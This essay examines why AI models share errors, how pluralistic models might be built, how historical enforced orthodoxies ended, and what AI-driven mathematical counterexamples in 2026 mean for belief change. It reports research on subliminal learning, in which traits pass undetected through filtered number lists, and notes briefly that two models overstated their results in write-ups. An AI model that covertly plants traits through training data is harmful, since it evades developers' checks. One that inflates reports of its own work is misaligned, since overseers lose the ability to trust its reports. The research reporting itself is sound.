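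In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) found that all 67 models in the study, from 21 providers, failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems. A user who consulted every model would not have found a correct answer to any of those 17. This shared failure rate of 5.2% was more than twice what the models' pairwise correlations predicted, though the exact ratio is uncertain because it rests on so few problems.

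### Why models resemble one another

Nobody has established how much each possible cause contributes to the mistakes that models share. Developers train on overlapping public text, as *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) points out, so their models can inherit the same mistakes. Spiro found that human forecasters were already biased on roughly the same kinds of questions as the models before ChatGPT's release, although this comparison covers only five categories.

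Post-training may narrow the range of answers further. Developers often use a reward model, a program that predicts which answers people will prefer, to decide what to reinforce. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers and found that reward models' scores matched these ratings less well when the answers were about equally good or when people disagreed. If a reward model favours one of several equally good answers, training with it will lead an assistant to keep giving that one. However, when Hossain and colleagues trained three small models this way, the correlation between the models' errors fell slightly, from 0.17 to 0.15. So preference training alone probably doesn't explain why leading models make correlated errors.

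Developers also compare versions of their models on many of the same benchmarks, most of which accept only one answer per question. A version that gave unusual but defensible answers would score worse and might never be released. Finally, models learn from one another's outputs, through distillation or because so much of the web is now AI-written.

### Traits that pass through lists of numbers

Distillation can pass on traits that nobody can see in the training text. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect, called subliminal learning, in 2025. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría repeated part of that work in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026). For example, they told a "teacher" model that it loved pandas and had it continue lists of numbers. They removed anything that wasn't a number and trained a "student" model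 on 10,000 of the lists. The student then named pandas as its favourite animal more often than a student trained on an ordinary teacher's numbers.

They also tested preferences for politicians. After training on numbers from a teacher that favoured Donald Trump, one student named Trump in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for the control. But the effect was reversed for a few animals and almost absent in Ministral, one of the three models they tested.

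The usual explanation is that teacher and student start from the same base model. A model's behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and changing them to make the teacher favour pandas also slightly changes the lists it writes. Training a student with the same starting parameters to imitate those lists moves its parameters in roughly the same direction, so it also comes to favour pandas. The same lists would have a different effect on a student with different starting parameters.

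Later experiments suggest that a shared base makes a large difference but isn't necessary. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained small open models under many settings and looked at the runs in which the student's preference exceeded that of every control. In these runs, the preference typically rose by 35 percentage points with a shared base, and by 0.8 points when the student had different starting values and had seen its training text in a different order.

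*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) trained a Qwen model and a Llama model on a million number lists from another Qwen model that had been told to love cats. The trained Qwen model then named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers, and the Llama model in a few per cent. *Beyond Owls* (2026) found that skill at counting letters did not pass to a different base model. But in *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026), a Qwen model told that it was GPT passed that identity to Google's Gemma, even though the researchers had removed every mention of the name from the training data.

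Hidden transfer therefore matters most within one company's line of models, or among models that outsiders build on the same free base model. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) trained models on their predecessors' filtered outputs, and all three lines still expressed the original trait after ten generations. A developer who wanted to remove an old value could not rely on filtering the training text.

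Values transfer less strongly through unrelated data when the models come from rival companies, though distillation, which trains one model on another's answers, can still pass on values that those answers openly state. Most of these experiments used simple preferences, so it is unclear how well something like a view on free speech would transfer through unrelated data.

### Three ways for a model to be pluralistic

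If rival models tend to agree, another option is to make each one present more than one view. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three ways to do this. The table applies them to whether doctors should be allowed to help terminally ill patients die.

| Kind of pluralism | What the model does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overton | Gives all the reasonable answers | Sets out the main positions for and against |
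| Steerable | Takes a particular perspective on request | Answers as a Catholic theologian would |
| Distributional | Gives each answer as often as a chosen population does | Says yes in 60% of conversations if 60% of people would |

Overton pluralism is named after the Overton window, the range of ideas that a public considers acceptable. It is the only one of the three that reliably shows users a view they didn't think to ask for. But somebody has to decide which answers are reasonable. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if there is suggestive evidence for it or if a significant part of the population agrees with it. Benjamin Lay's view of slavery would have failed the popularity test in 1738, so a model would have included it only if the developer counted moral arguments as evidence.

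Steerable pluralism would have helped a Quaker who already knew about Lay and wanted to hear his case. Distributional pluralism could keep opinion from changing, just as tutors that taught the average view would, but it would also keep rare views in circulation. A view held by 1% of people would appear in about ten million of every billion conversations, though many of the users who saw it would mistake it for the standard answer.

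Developers can score Overton pluralism by measuring what share of the views people hold appears in an answer. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a model can look more pluralistic by adding views that nobody supports, so a good test must also check for those. A neutral tone doesn't ensure a range of views, and *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) cites research in which models that covered more viewpoints tended to be less politically neutral.

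### National models and community versions

Some countries are building their own models. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes a Swiss model from two public universities and the national supercomputing centre. Its training text covers 1,811 languages, and about 40% of it is not in English. The developers also published their data pipeline, training code and intermediate versions, so outsiders can investigate where an answer came from, which they can't do with ChatGPT.

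There is a good case for models like this. Wright and colleagues compared models' claims about eight countries with Wikipedia. For five countries, the claims matched the English Wikipedia significantly more than the local-language one, and the reverse was true for none. The researchers asked their questions in English, which may account for part of the gap.

But Apertus was also trained on the public web, so it may share many of its rivals' errors. Benchmark scores can't show whether it does, so researchers would need to measure how strongly its mistakes and opinions correlate with those of American and Chinese models. A national model also adds little variety if few people use it, and it could give a government another way to control what people hear, as Chinese models do.

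Communities with less money can adapt an existing model to their own views. This is much cheaper than training a new one, but the adapted model keeps much of what the base model learned. Kim and colleagues found that pairs of models with the same base architecture gave the same wrong answer about 8 percentage points more often than other pairs. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a system called Modular Pluralism, in which one model merges the answers of several community models. The merging model could still leave out the least familiar view.

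### Agreement on facts, and users in separate camps

Models should agree that the Earth goes round the Sun. An assistant that gave equal space to the alternative would mislead people, and Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that a badly chosen Overton window can create this kind of false balance. They would therefore give a range of answers only to questions with no single correct answer.

Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as correct if people can conclusively verify it, or if an overwhelming majority of people from various backgrounds would accept it. The second test is a problem, because the acid theory of ulcers might well have passed it in 1955. A safer rule would treat an answer as settled only on the strength of the evidence. For everything else, an assistant could state how much support each answer has, as Sorensen and colleagues suggest. A patient in 1985 would then have heard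 about the bacterium and how few specialists believed it caused ulcers.

The opposite worry is that diverse models would sort people into camps. If people could choose between a conservative assistant and a progressive one, many would pick the one that agreed with them. A single assistant could also divide people this way by adapting to each user, which *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) classes as a form of steerable pluralism. Society would still hold several views, but each camp's beliefs could be locked in. In Zollman's simulations, doctors with strong opinions and few connections never agreed on the better drug.

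Separate camps are probably still better than one camp containing everybody, because people who leave one have somewhere to go. But variety within each assistant would avoid sorting people into camps, and some of it may be easy to add. Schaeffer and colleagues found that rewording a request, for example by telling the model to avoid the metaphor most models would choose, cut the most common idea's share of classifiable answers from 48% to about 35%. The number of distinct ideas did not clearly rise, so the models mostly spread their answers more evenly over ideas they already had. A company could put such an instruction in its system prompt, and users would get more varied answers without having to know that they were missing anything.

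## The Index of Forbidden Books and Lysenko's biology: how enforced orthodoxies ended

Authorities in the past have enforced agreement by law, whereas nobody orders AI developers to build models that make the same mistakes. From 1559 to 1966 the Catholic Church kept a list of books that Catholics were forbidden to read, and in 1948 the Soviet government banned genetics. Both orthodoxies eventually ended, so they are useful evidence of what can end one.

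Harold Innis, a Canadian economic historian, called such arrangements monopolies of knowledge. Writing around 1950, he argued that a small group can hold power by controlling a society's main means of communication. In ancient Egypt, for example, writing took so long to learn that priests and scribes had a monopoly on it. Innis expected challenges to these monopolies to come from the margins of society. Almost anyone can use AI easily, unlike hieroglyphs, but only a few companies can build the leading systems, so his idea still fits fairly well.

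### How the Church examined and corrected books

Pope Paul IV ordered the first long Roman list of banned books in 1559. A 1564 revision had three parts: authors whose entire work the Church condemned, including anything they might write later; particular books by authors who remained in the Church; and anonymous works. The Inquisition, the Church's court for heresy, could excommunicate people who kept banned books and confiscate their property. A committee of clergy, the Congregation of the Index, came to manage the list. It could ban a book outright or forbid it "until corrected", meaning Catholics could read it once someone had removed or rewritten certain passages.

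The Church did not object to Copernicus at first. Pope Clement VII heard about his Sun-centred system in 1533 and liked it, and senior clergy urged Copernicus to publish. His book appeared in 1543, and astronomers valued it for its calculations. But in 1616 the Church declared the theory foolish and heretical, and the Congregation of the Index banned the book until it was corrected. The corrections, issued in 1620, removed or changed nine sentences that presented the theory as certain. Astronomers could keep using the calculations if they treated the Earth's motion as a convenient assumption. The censors left the mathematics alone and changed how sure Copernicus sounded. A developer could use post-training to make the same kind of change to an AI's answers.

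In 1758 the Church stopped banning books simply for teaching that the Earth moves, but Copernicus's book stayed on the Index. *Catholic Censorship and the Demise of Knowledge Production in Early Modern Italy* (Blasutto and de la Croix, 2023) dates its removal to 1846, while other accounts give 1835. Either way, the ban lasted more than a century after most astronomers had accepted that the Earth moves.

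### What censorship cost Italian scholarship

To estimate the damage, Blasutto and de la Croix listed scholars at Italian universities and academies between 1400 and 1750. They counted each scholar's publications in modern library catalogues, including later editions, and noted whose books the Church had censored. The median published scholar had 93 publications in 1470–1539 and 27 in 1680–1749. The median for Europe as a whole hardly changed, going from 53 to 51.

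At first, censored authors were far more prominent than other authors. The gap later narrowed, as one would expect if talented people had moved to safer subjects. Michelangelo Ricci may be an example, since he gave up mathematics and became an authority on Church law.

In the researchers' model, each generation learns from the books it can find and then produces either conformist or non-conformist work. Let r be the ratio of non-conformist to conformist work, and β the share of non-conformist books that censors keep from readers. The ratio in the next generation is

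(1 − β) × r².

The ratio is squared because, when non-conformist work is common, its authors have more of it to learn from and the work they find is better. Without censorship, non-conformist work takes over if it starts above 50% of the total and dies out if it starts below. Blocking 18% of it, the rate that best fits the Italian data, raises this threshold to 1/(2 − 0.18), or about 55%. In the model, the non-conformist share in Italy was just under 52% before the Index, between the two thresholds.

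| Period | Non-conformist share with censorship | Without censorship |
|---|---|---|
| 1470–1539 | 52% | 52% |
| 1540–1609 | 48% | 53% |
| 1610–1679 | 41% | 56% |
| 1680–1749 | 29% | 62% |

Blasutto and de la Croix conclude that without censorship, the average logarithm of publications per scholar would have been 43% higher by the last period. About half of the loss came from a shift to conformist work, and the rest came from books that readers could not get. Falling incomes had about a quarter as much effect as censorship.

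The 43% is easy to misread because it refers to logarithms. A rise from 4.2 to 6.0 on that scale means about six times as many publications for a typical scholar. That is slightly more than the gap between Italy and Britain, where the median was 137, and it seems a lot to blame on the Index alone. Alternative versions of the model gave figures from 27% to 59%. The model includes Italy's other troubles only through lower incomes, so its estimate of censorship's effect may include harm that wars or plagues did in other ways. The result is also sensitive to the starting value. If Italy had started at 49%, non-conformist work would have declined without any censors.

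Still, the model shows how AI systems could weaken unorthodox work without hiding it completely. In a field where such work was barely sustaining itself, showing it to researchers somewhat less often might be enough.

### Mokyr's argument about a divided Europe

The Church struggled to enforce the Index outside Italy. In 1638, while Galileo was under house arrest for defending Copernicus, a printer in Leiden, in the Protestant Netherlands, published his last book.

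The economic historian Joel Mokyr thinks escape routes like this were essential to modern science. *Commanding Nature by Obeying Her* (Spolaore, 2019), a review of Mokyr's book *A Culture of Growth*, explains that Europe was politically divided but culturally united. No ruler could suppress an idea everywhere, and an idea that survived in one country could reach the others because scholars shared Latin and wrote to one another across borders. The philosopher David Hume had similarly argued in 1742 that division into small states favours learning by limiting authority. Courts also competed to host famous thinkers, according to Times Higher Education's review of Mokyr's book.

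In a passage quoted in *Mokyr on Enlightenment* (2017), Mokyr argues that fairly minor changes to history could have left Europe under a Catholic regime hostile to new ideas.

Many historians reject another part of his argument, that formal science was essential to the Industrial Revolution. Mokyr concedes that science had no direct effect on the main advances in textiles and iron, but says it helped elsewhere and kept progress from petering out. This dispute concerns economic growth more than whether dissenting ideas survived. Prospect's *A Culture of Growth* objects that Mokyr neglects rhetoric, anthropology and literary criticism, and so lacks the tools to explain why people changed their minds. This objection is more relevant, because dissenters who can publish safely may still fail to persuade anyone.

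Political division also brought wars and trade barriers, though Spolaore says its cultural benefits might have outweighed them. Spolaore also questions Mokyr's confidence that the rest of Europe would have industrialised without Britain's example, given how strongly Mokyr emphasises chance elsewhere in his argument.

Italy itself doesn't fit the argument neatly. It was divided into several states, yet Blasutto and de la Croix found that censored authors were spread fairly evenly across its regions. They suggest that rivalry between the states limited how harshly the Church could censor. But division seems to protect dissenters mainly where rulers disagree about what to suppress.

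### The Soviet ban on genetics

Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist from a Ukrainian peasant family, denied that genes exist and believed that plants pass on changes caused by their surroundings. He became prominent around 1930 by promising bigger harvests from seeds chilled before sowing. The Soviet Union was desperate for food, and the authorities ordered farms to use the method before anyone had tested it properly. By 1935 the method had proved laborious and sometimes harmful. Lysenko blamed enemies, an explanation that appealed to Stalin. In 1940 police arrested his most distinguished opponent, the plant geneticist Nikolai Vavilov, who died of starvation in prison in 1943.

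Biologists could nevertheless teach genetics and criticise Lysenko until August 1948, when he held a week-long meeting of the national academy of agricultural sciences. Only eight of the 56 speakers defended genetics, according to *Lysenkoism Against Genetics* (Borinskaya, Ermolaev and Kolchinsky, 2019). In his closing speech, Lysenko announced that the Communist Party's Central Committee had approved his report. Three of the eight recanted at once, and four did so later. The Party expelled Joseph Rapoport, the only one who did not recant, and he could not return to science for about ten years.

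That autumn the authorities dismissed 127 teachers, including 66 professors. Altogether they dismissed, demoted or removed several thousand people from senior posts. They also destroyed textbooks and the mutant strains that geneticists had bred for research.

Some scientists complied only in public. Pavel Luk'ianenko, who had used genetics to breed a rust-resistant wheat, told the meeting that his work followed Lysenko's school. The physicist Sergei Vavilov, Nikolai's brother and president of the Academy of Sciences, endorsed Lysenko's ideas but wrote in his diary, "Everything is so sad and shameful". In return for this endorsement, he was able to carry out the Academy's purge internally, and it lost fewer staff than the universities did.

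### How physicists sheltered geneticists

Party ideologists had also planned a meeting to condemn relativity and quantum physics, but they dropped it because the Soviet Union needed nuclear weapons. *The nuclear shield in the ’thirty-year war’ of physicists against ignorant criticism* (1999) describes the episode as part of physicists' struggle of almost thirty years against political interference.

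After Stalin died in 1953, physicists used their standing to help biologists. In 1955 more than 300 scientists, including leaders of the nuclear and space programmes, signed a letter demanding an end to Lysenko's dominance. Lysenko lost the presidency of the agricultural academy but remained an adviser to the new Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev.

Physics institutes then set up their own genetics laboratories in 1956 and 1957. They could justify this officially because the government needed to know how radiation affects heredity, a concern the historian Ichikawa also emphasises. *Emergence of Molecular Biology*, an undated history, records that Sos Alikhanian, one of the eight who had defended genetics in 1948, later ran a laboratory at the Kurchatov Institute of Atomic Energy.

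Igor Kurchatov, who led the Soviet atomic programme, also pressed for a genetics institute in Novosibirsk, Siberia. A former staff member tells the story in *The Weissmanist–Morganist Strongold in Siberia*. The founders called it the Institute of Cytology and Genetics, putting a little-known word for the study of cells first. One recruit had managed a state farm since losing his research career, and another had played the piano for a living. After Khrushchev's first visit, the sign at the institute's building site was replaced with one for an institute of catalysis. But the geneticists kept working, and by 1961 they had bred a sugar beet that raised yields by 15%.

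The Party removed Khrushchev in October 1964, and Ichikawa dates the end of Lysenko's dominance to the following year. Lysenko's followers lost much less than he did. Pavel Lobanov, who had chaired the 1948 meeting, was president of the agricultural academy from 1965 to 1978, and an unofficial ban on criticising Lysenko lasted until the mid-1980s.

### Five conditions for breaking an orthodoxy

The two cases suggest five conditions that helped to end these monopolies, though neither case supports all of them equally.

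| Condition | Roman Index | Lysenko's biology |
|---|---|---|
| Places outside its reach | Strong support: authors could publish in Protestant countries | Strong support: genetics advanced abroad, and the discovery of DNA's structure made Lysenko look absurd |
| Surviving copies | Strong support: banned books survived abroad | Some support: foreign books and some trained geneticists survived |
| Failures nobody could hide | Little support: the loss to scholarship was hard to see | Some support: farm workers and scientists reported failures, but he kept power for decades |
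| Protected dissenters | Little support: the Church censored even a member of the Congregation of the Index | Strong support: physicists sheltered geneticists |
| Change of ruler | Mixed: one pope imposed the list and another abolished it | Mixed: Khrushchev's rise saved Lysenko and his fall ended his power |

No single company controls AI everywhere. American and Chinese companies compete, people can download many models, and China's rules for chatbots do not bind developers elsewhere. But researchers in Leiden and Rome may now ask the same assistant, whereas Galileo's printer in Leiden did not get his opinions from Rome. Even different assistants can give them the same wrong answers, because leading models share many of their errors. The AI market may therefore resemble Italy under the Index, where several powers held much the same doctrine.

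Skills are harder to preserve than books, which no AI company can remove from all the world's libraries. The Siberian institute began recruiting within about ten years of the ban, when people trained in genetics were still of working age. If biologists let AI design and interpret their experiments for forty years, a similar institute might find nobody with the skills it needed.

Bad harvests are easy to see, yet Lysenko kept his influence from 1935 to 1964 despite poor results by promising new successes and having the authorities suppress his critics. AI companies have no such power over their critics, and their competitors profit from publicising their mistakes, so a harmful medical answer should come to light much sooner. But an AI could be wrong about the moral status of animals for centuries, because that error would cause no visible failure like a bad harvest.

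Soviet physicists could speak up for genetics because the government needed them. Most critics of AI companies don't need that protection, because they work elsewhere and face no punishment, but they may lack the influence to get a model changed. Doctors have some influence because developers need their help to make medical answers safe, while historians and philosophers probably have less.

A change of ruler can weaken an orthodoxy or revive it. By 1952 Stalin was losing patience with Lysenko and let a botany journal criticise him, but Khrushchev then restored Lysenko's political support. A new head of an AI company could likewise correct a model's values or make them worse, and could act much faster than a new pope or Soviet leader could. The old values might persist if developers trained later models on an earlier model's answers, much as Lysenko's followers went on teaching students after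 he fell.

### Coercion and convenience

The main difference between these monopolies and AI is that the Church and the Soviet government punished people for disagreeing, while people choose AI answers because they are useful. This makes AI's influence easier to escape, because people can read a book instead without losing their jobs and can say publicly that they think an answer is wrong.

However, people under coercion can also tell that someone is hiding something. The Index was a published list of books the Church feared, and Soviet geneticists knew exactly what they could not teach. Many of them never changed their minds, so genetics could revive quickly once the pressure eased. By contrast, people who accept an AI's answer because its answers are usually good have no private dissenting view to return to.

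Soviet microbiology suggests how an orthodoxy can last without much coercion. Aleksandr Imshenetskii, who ran the Academy's Institute of Microbiology from 1949, visited laboratories in Japan, England and the United States but still doubted that Western work on bacterial genetics was sound or useful. He believed that the environment could directly change what bacteria inherit. Fear of Lysenko probably doesn't fully explain such views, because some Western microbiologists held similar ones and Lysenko criticised Soviet microbiologists for theirs. *Emergence of Molecular Biology* attributes part of the resistance to the discipline's traditions. Soviet research on bacterial genetics reached a proper scale only after 1966, when one of the few Soviet microbiologists already doing it took charge of another institute. Lysenko's fall had probably helped, but Imshenetskii was still running his institute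 in the late 1960s.

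## Mathematical beliefs that AI overturned in 2026, and the case for faster change

In 2026, AI systems produced several valid counterexamples to mathematical beliefs. A mathematician who sees one has to give up the belief at once, whereas Soviet microbiologists could keep doubting Western genetics for years because no single result forced them to stop. The 2026 reversals are the strongest evidence against the idea that relying on AI will freeze beliefs, because the systems had learned from text in which most experts held the opposite view.

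### What experts believed, and what AI found

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Points spaced one unit apart along a line give n − 1 pairs, and a square grid with the same spacing gives about 2n. Erdős found a rescaled grid that does slightly better. He conjectured that no arrangement could do much better, and that for large n the number of pairs would grow more slowly than n^1.01, or n to any other fixed power above 1.

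In May an internal OpenAI model disproved this by finding arrangements in which the number of pairs grows like a fixed power above 1. The mathematician Will Sawin has since shown that the power can be 1.014, according to OpenAI (2026). Outside mathematicians checked the proof, and nine of them discuss it in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026). Bloom thinks most people who worked on the problem had tried to prove Erdős right. Gowers had thought about the problem a little, but it never occurred to him to try to prove Erdős wrong.

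The Jacobian conjecture, posed in 1939, is about maps that use polynomial formulas to move each point of space to another point. If a quantity called the Jacobian determinant is never zero, the map can be undone near every point. The conjecture was that any such map can also be undone over the whole space, so that no two points land on the same spot. Academics had spent decades trying to prove it, according to a report reposted by Human Progress.

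In July Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's Claude Fable 5 to find a map in three dimensions that passes the test but sends three different points to the same place. Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, explains that a brute-force search was unlikely to find it because about 1,300 coefficients had to cancel, and a typical polynomial of that size has only 120 numbers to adjust. But checking the map takes only a brief calculation. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, confirmed it with the proof-checking program Isabelle within a day or so of the announcement. The two-dimensional case was still open when Tao wrote.

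The beliefs overturned in October were about how fast computers can solve certain problems. One problem, 3SUM, is to determine whether any three of n given numbers add up to zero, and the textbook method takes about n² steps. Another is to find the shortest route between every pair of n places, which takes about n³ steps. After nobody had lowered either exponent for decades, computer scientists adopted the hypothesis that nobody could, and used it to argue that many other problems must be hard too.

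Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026), in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, lowered the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995. An internal Anthropic model had found the algorithm, in a session without human input, after an employee asked it to verify and improve some cryptographic constructions. The two researchers had once tried similar approaches and failed. They simplified and extended the algorithm, and an Anthropic model then verified the main results in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. The hypothesis had ruled out any lower exponent, though the gain has no practical use yet because n^1.9992 is only about 1% smaller than n² for a million numbers.

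The fast Fourier transform, which breaks a signal down into its frequencies, takes about n log n steps, which had been the record since the 1960s. On 6 October OpenAI released 372 results, including a method that takes very slightly fewer steps, as Aaronson (2026) describes in *The Mathocalypse*. On 24 November the company proved that the number of steps needed is about n times the square root of log n, counting only linear operations. That proof has also been checked in Lean, Maier (2026) reports in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims*. A proof that the exponent for multiplying matrices is exactly 9/4 came out the same evening. Over the years, Aaronson (2026) writes in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, colleagues had often said with extreme confidence that it was 2.

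AI also confirmed many beliefs. Most mathematicians expected the Riemann hypothesis to be true, and in November Alpöge got a proof of it from Anthropic's models, with 17.4 million lines of Lean (Aaronson, *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Only 78 of OpenAI's 372 October results were counterexamples (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, *On mass-produced math*, 2026). This mixture is reassuring because a system that always contradicted the experts would be no more responsive to evidence than one that always agreed with them.

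### Why a model trained on consensus can overturn it

These models learned mathematics and mathematicians' beliefs about it from the same text. The unit distance proof applies tools from algebraic number theory to a geometry problem. Its main tools were well known to number theorists, but geometers had little reason to learn them. The model was trained on the literature of both fields.

Bloom lists four things that a person would have needed to find the proof:

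- to spend significant time on the problem at all
- to try seriously to disprove the conjecture, although Erdős kept saying it was true
- to believe that Erdős's construction could be improved by using more complicated number systems
- to know enough of the relevant number theory to see that such systems exist

If one in ten suitable mathematicians met each condition, and the conditions were independent, only one in 10,000 would meet all four. The third was especially unlikely because, as Sawin explains, the most natural generalisation of Erdős's construction gives exactly Erdős's answer for every number system, so a person who tried it would have seen no reason to continue.

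An AI can keep trying because each attempt costs so little. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, most of its October results came from a single prompt to a single agent. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that each result took $100 to $1,000 of computing. The model had been given about 4,000 problems. If the failures cost as much as the successes, OpenAI spent between $1,000 and $11,000 for each problem on which the model made progress. The model fully solved 63% of those. At a few hundred dollars an attempt, it makes sense to have an AI try to disprove even conjectures that are probably true, whereas a mathematician who spent a year trying to disprove one would risk a year's salary and perhaps a career.

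That partly answers the worry that one assistant could discourage 200 researchers from pursuing the same unpopular idea. Someone who runs the assistant on a list of problems, and asks for both a proof and a disproof of each, always gets an attempt at the unpopular answer. Litt, another of the nine mathematicians, suggests that earlier researchers may have anchored on a wrong belief, and notes that the best autonomous results so far came from working through entire lists in this way.

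Training also matters. In post-training for mathematics, developers can reward answers that a program marks as correct instead of answers that people like, so the model gets no reward for agreeing with experts who are wrong. Companies publish little about how they trained their internal models, so it is hard to say how much such training contributed compared with how easily AI can attempt problems.

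The assistants people use may still repeat the old belief. A couple of days after Alpöge's announcement, Cook (2026), in *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere*, asked Claude whether most mathematicians had expected the Jacobian conjecture to be true before the counterexample was found. Claude replied that no counterexample had been found and that the problem was still open, even though a Claude model had refuted the conjecture. It offered to look into the claim if Cook had a source. The new result was not yet in any model's training text, and the assistant evidently hadn't searched for it.

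### Where checking is slow or disputed

Mathematicians accept a reversal quickly because it takes little effort to check and they agree on what counts as passing the check. Few other fields have both advantages.

| Question | What settles it | Roughly how long that takes |
|---|---|---|
| Does this map break the Jacobian conjecture? | A short calculation | Minutes |
| Does this training method produce better models? | Experiments on computers | Hours to months |
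| Does eating peanut early prevent allergy? | A trial that follows infants | Five years |
| Is it wrong to kill pigs for food? | No agreed test | – |

In medicine, AI can generate ideas quickly without making trials any cheaper. Suppose a model proposes 1,000 challenges to medical consensus and 1 in 50 is right. If funders can afford ten trials and choose at random, they will test an average of only 0.2 correct ideas. To do better, they would probably ask an AI to rank the proposals. If it ranked them by how well they fitted the existing literature, the consensus would influence which challenges to it were tested. In 1950, such a ranking would have put a bacterial cause of ulcers near the bottom. Mathematicians don't have to guess which unpopular ideas deserve a hearing, because the checker does the sorting.

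Designing AI training methods falls in between, because experiments give a clear score but take time and money. Epoch AI, a research group, asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, despite thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. Both models also overstated their results in their write-ups. Fable 5 produced the Jacobian counterexample, so skill at overturning mathematical beliefs evidently doesn't transfer fully even to a neighbouring field with measurable results. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the human method.

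In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026) analysed 41.3 million research papers across the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as other scientists and received nearly five times as many citations. But research that used AI covered a range of topics about 5% smaller and led to less engagement between scientists. The researchers think AI draws people towards questions that already have plenty of data. Productive scientists may have adopted AI sooner, which would explain some of the difference in papers and citations. Most of the papers also used older, specialised tools to analyse data. And scientists in a field can study fewer topics while changing their minds about them faster.

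Something similar could happen in mathematics. The companies mostly give their models problems that are already famous, so the models mostly answer questions that an earlier generation thought important. But the 3SUM algorithm solved a problem that nobody had given the model. Overturning a belief can also lead people in new directions. *The sum-product conjecture is false for real numbers* (2026) overturns another well-known conjecture. It appeared in the same month as the unit distance disproof and cites the nine mathematicians' paper.

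### Belief without understanding

In September, 25 Fields Medal winners, including Tao, accepted in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026) that AI can solve major problems, but objected that solving them is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding. Fortune (2026) reports a similar complaint about the Jacobian counterexample, that current models give the "how" without the "why".

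People who understand a proof can notice when something is wrong with it. A Lean check also protects well against error, since anyone can rerun it without trusting the company or its model, but it only shows that the proof establishes the statement someone typed in. In October, 42% of OpenAI's results came with complete Lean proofs, but Leech and colleagues noted that nobody had yet confirmed that the typed statements matched the original problems. By then OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level.

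Aaronson now assumes that any proof directly from OpenAI or Anthropic is correct unless there is information to the contrary. This is sensible given the record, but it is also how people come to defer to a consensus-anchored assistant on everything else. Mathematicians can take that risk because they can check the proofs later, but someone who extends the same trust to history or ethics has no equivalent of the proof checker Lean.

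The gap between proving a result and understanding it may be short, at least for the results people care about most. When OpenAI released its proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which says that certain optimisation problems are hard even to solve approximately, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz found the write-up impossible to read without AI help. *More podcasts, conversations, talks* (Aaronson, 2026) recounts that within a month she gave a three-hour lecture on the proof, after studying it with colleagues and with GPT-6 Astra, though she did not get as far as the last part of the argument. Tao's explanation of the Jacobian counterexample took only days. It is less clear who will explain the other 370 papers.

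### Could AI speed up moral change?

The hopeful argument is that if good arguments tend to win once people hear them, AI should speed up moral progress by making all arguments easier to make and spread. A person with an unpopular view can now have an assistant draft the case for it, raise opponents' likely objections, and rewrite the result for readers in other countries, all in one evening. The abolitionists Benjamin Lay and Anthony Benezet spent much of their lives on that work.

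The Quaker record gives some reason for doubt, since a lack of arguments did not hold back the opponents of slavery. Its defenders would have had the same assistant. When everyone can produce ten times as many leaflets, readers will have no more time to read them, and many will let an AI choose what they read.

Part of moral argument does resemble a search for counterexamples. An assistant can go through someone's stated principles and find a case where two of them conflict, which could prompt people who had never noticed the conflict to reconsider. However, while a counterexample in mathematics refutes the conjecture, a moral contradiction shows only that some belief must be given up, not which one. The London Quakers who admitted that the slave trade broke the Golden Rule kept both the trade and the rule, and a determined slaveholder could have decided that the rule did not cover slaves.

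### The Habermas Machine

Researchers at Google DeepMind tested a different use of AI in moral and political disputes, which was to help people agree. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes their system, the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. More than 5,000 people in Britain took part, mostly in small groups. Each group member wrote an opinion on a public question. A language model then drafted many possible group statements, a second model predicted how each member would rank them, and the system presented the likely winner. Members criticised that statement, and the system revised it.

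Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and groups were less divided afterwards. The revised statements also included criticism from the minority instead of just restating the majority's view.

People who had never met saw a fair account of what the others thought and moved towards each other, which is roughly what Mill hoped discussion would do. This convergence could be read as progress, but the system selects statements for how highly the group will rank them. Including a claim that only one member accepts is likely to reduce support for a statement, whether or not the claim is true. The Philadelphia Yearly Meeting also acted only on general agreement, and its mild 1716 minute about buying slaves reads very much like the output of such a process. With a Habermas Machine, the Quakers might have agreed on that minute sooner and been more content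 with it.

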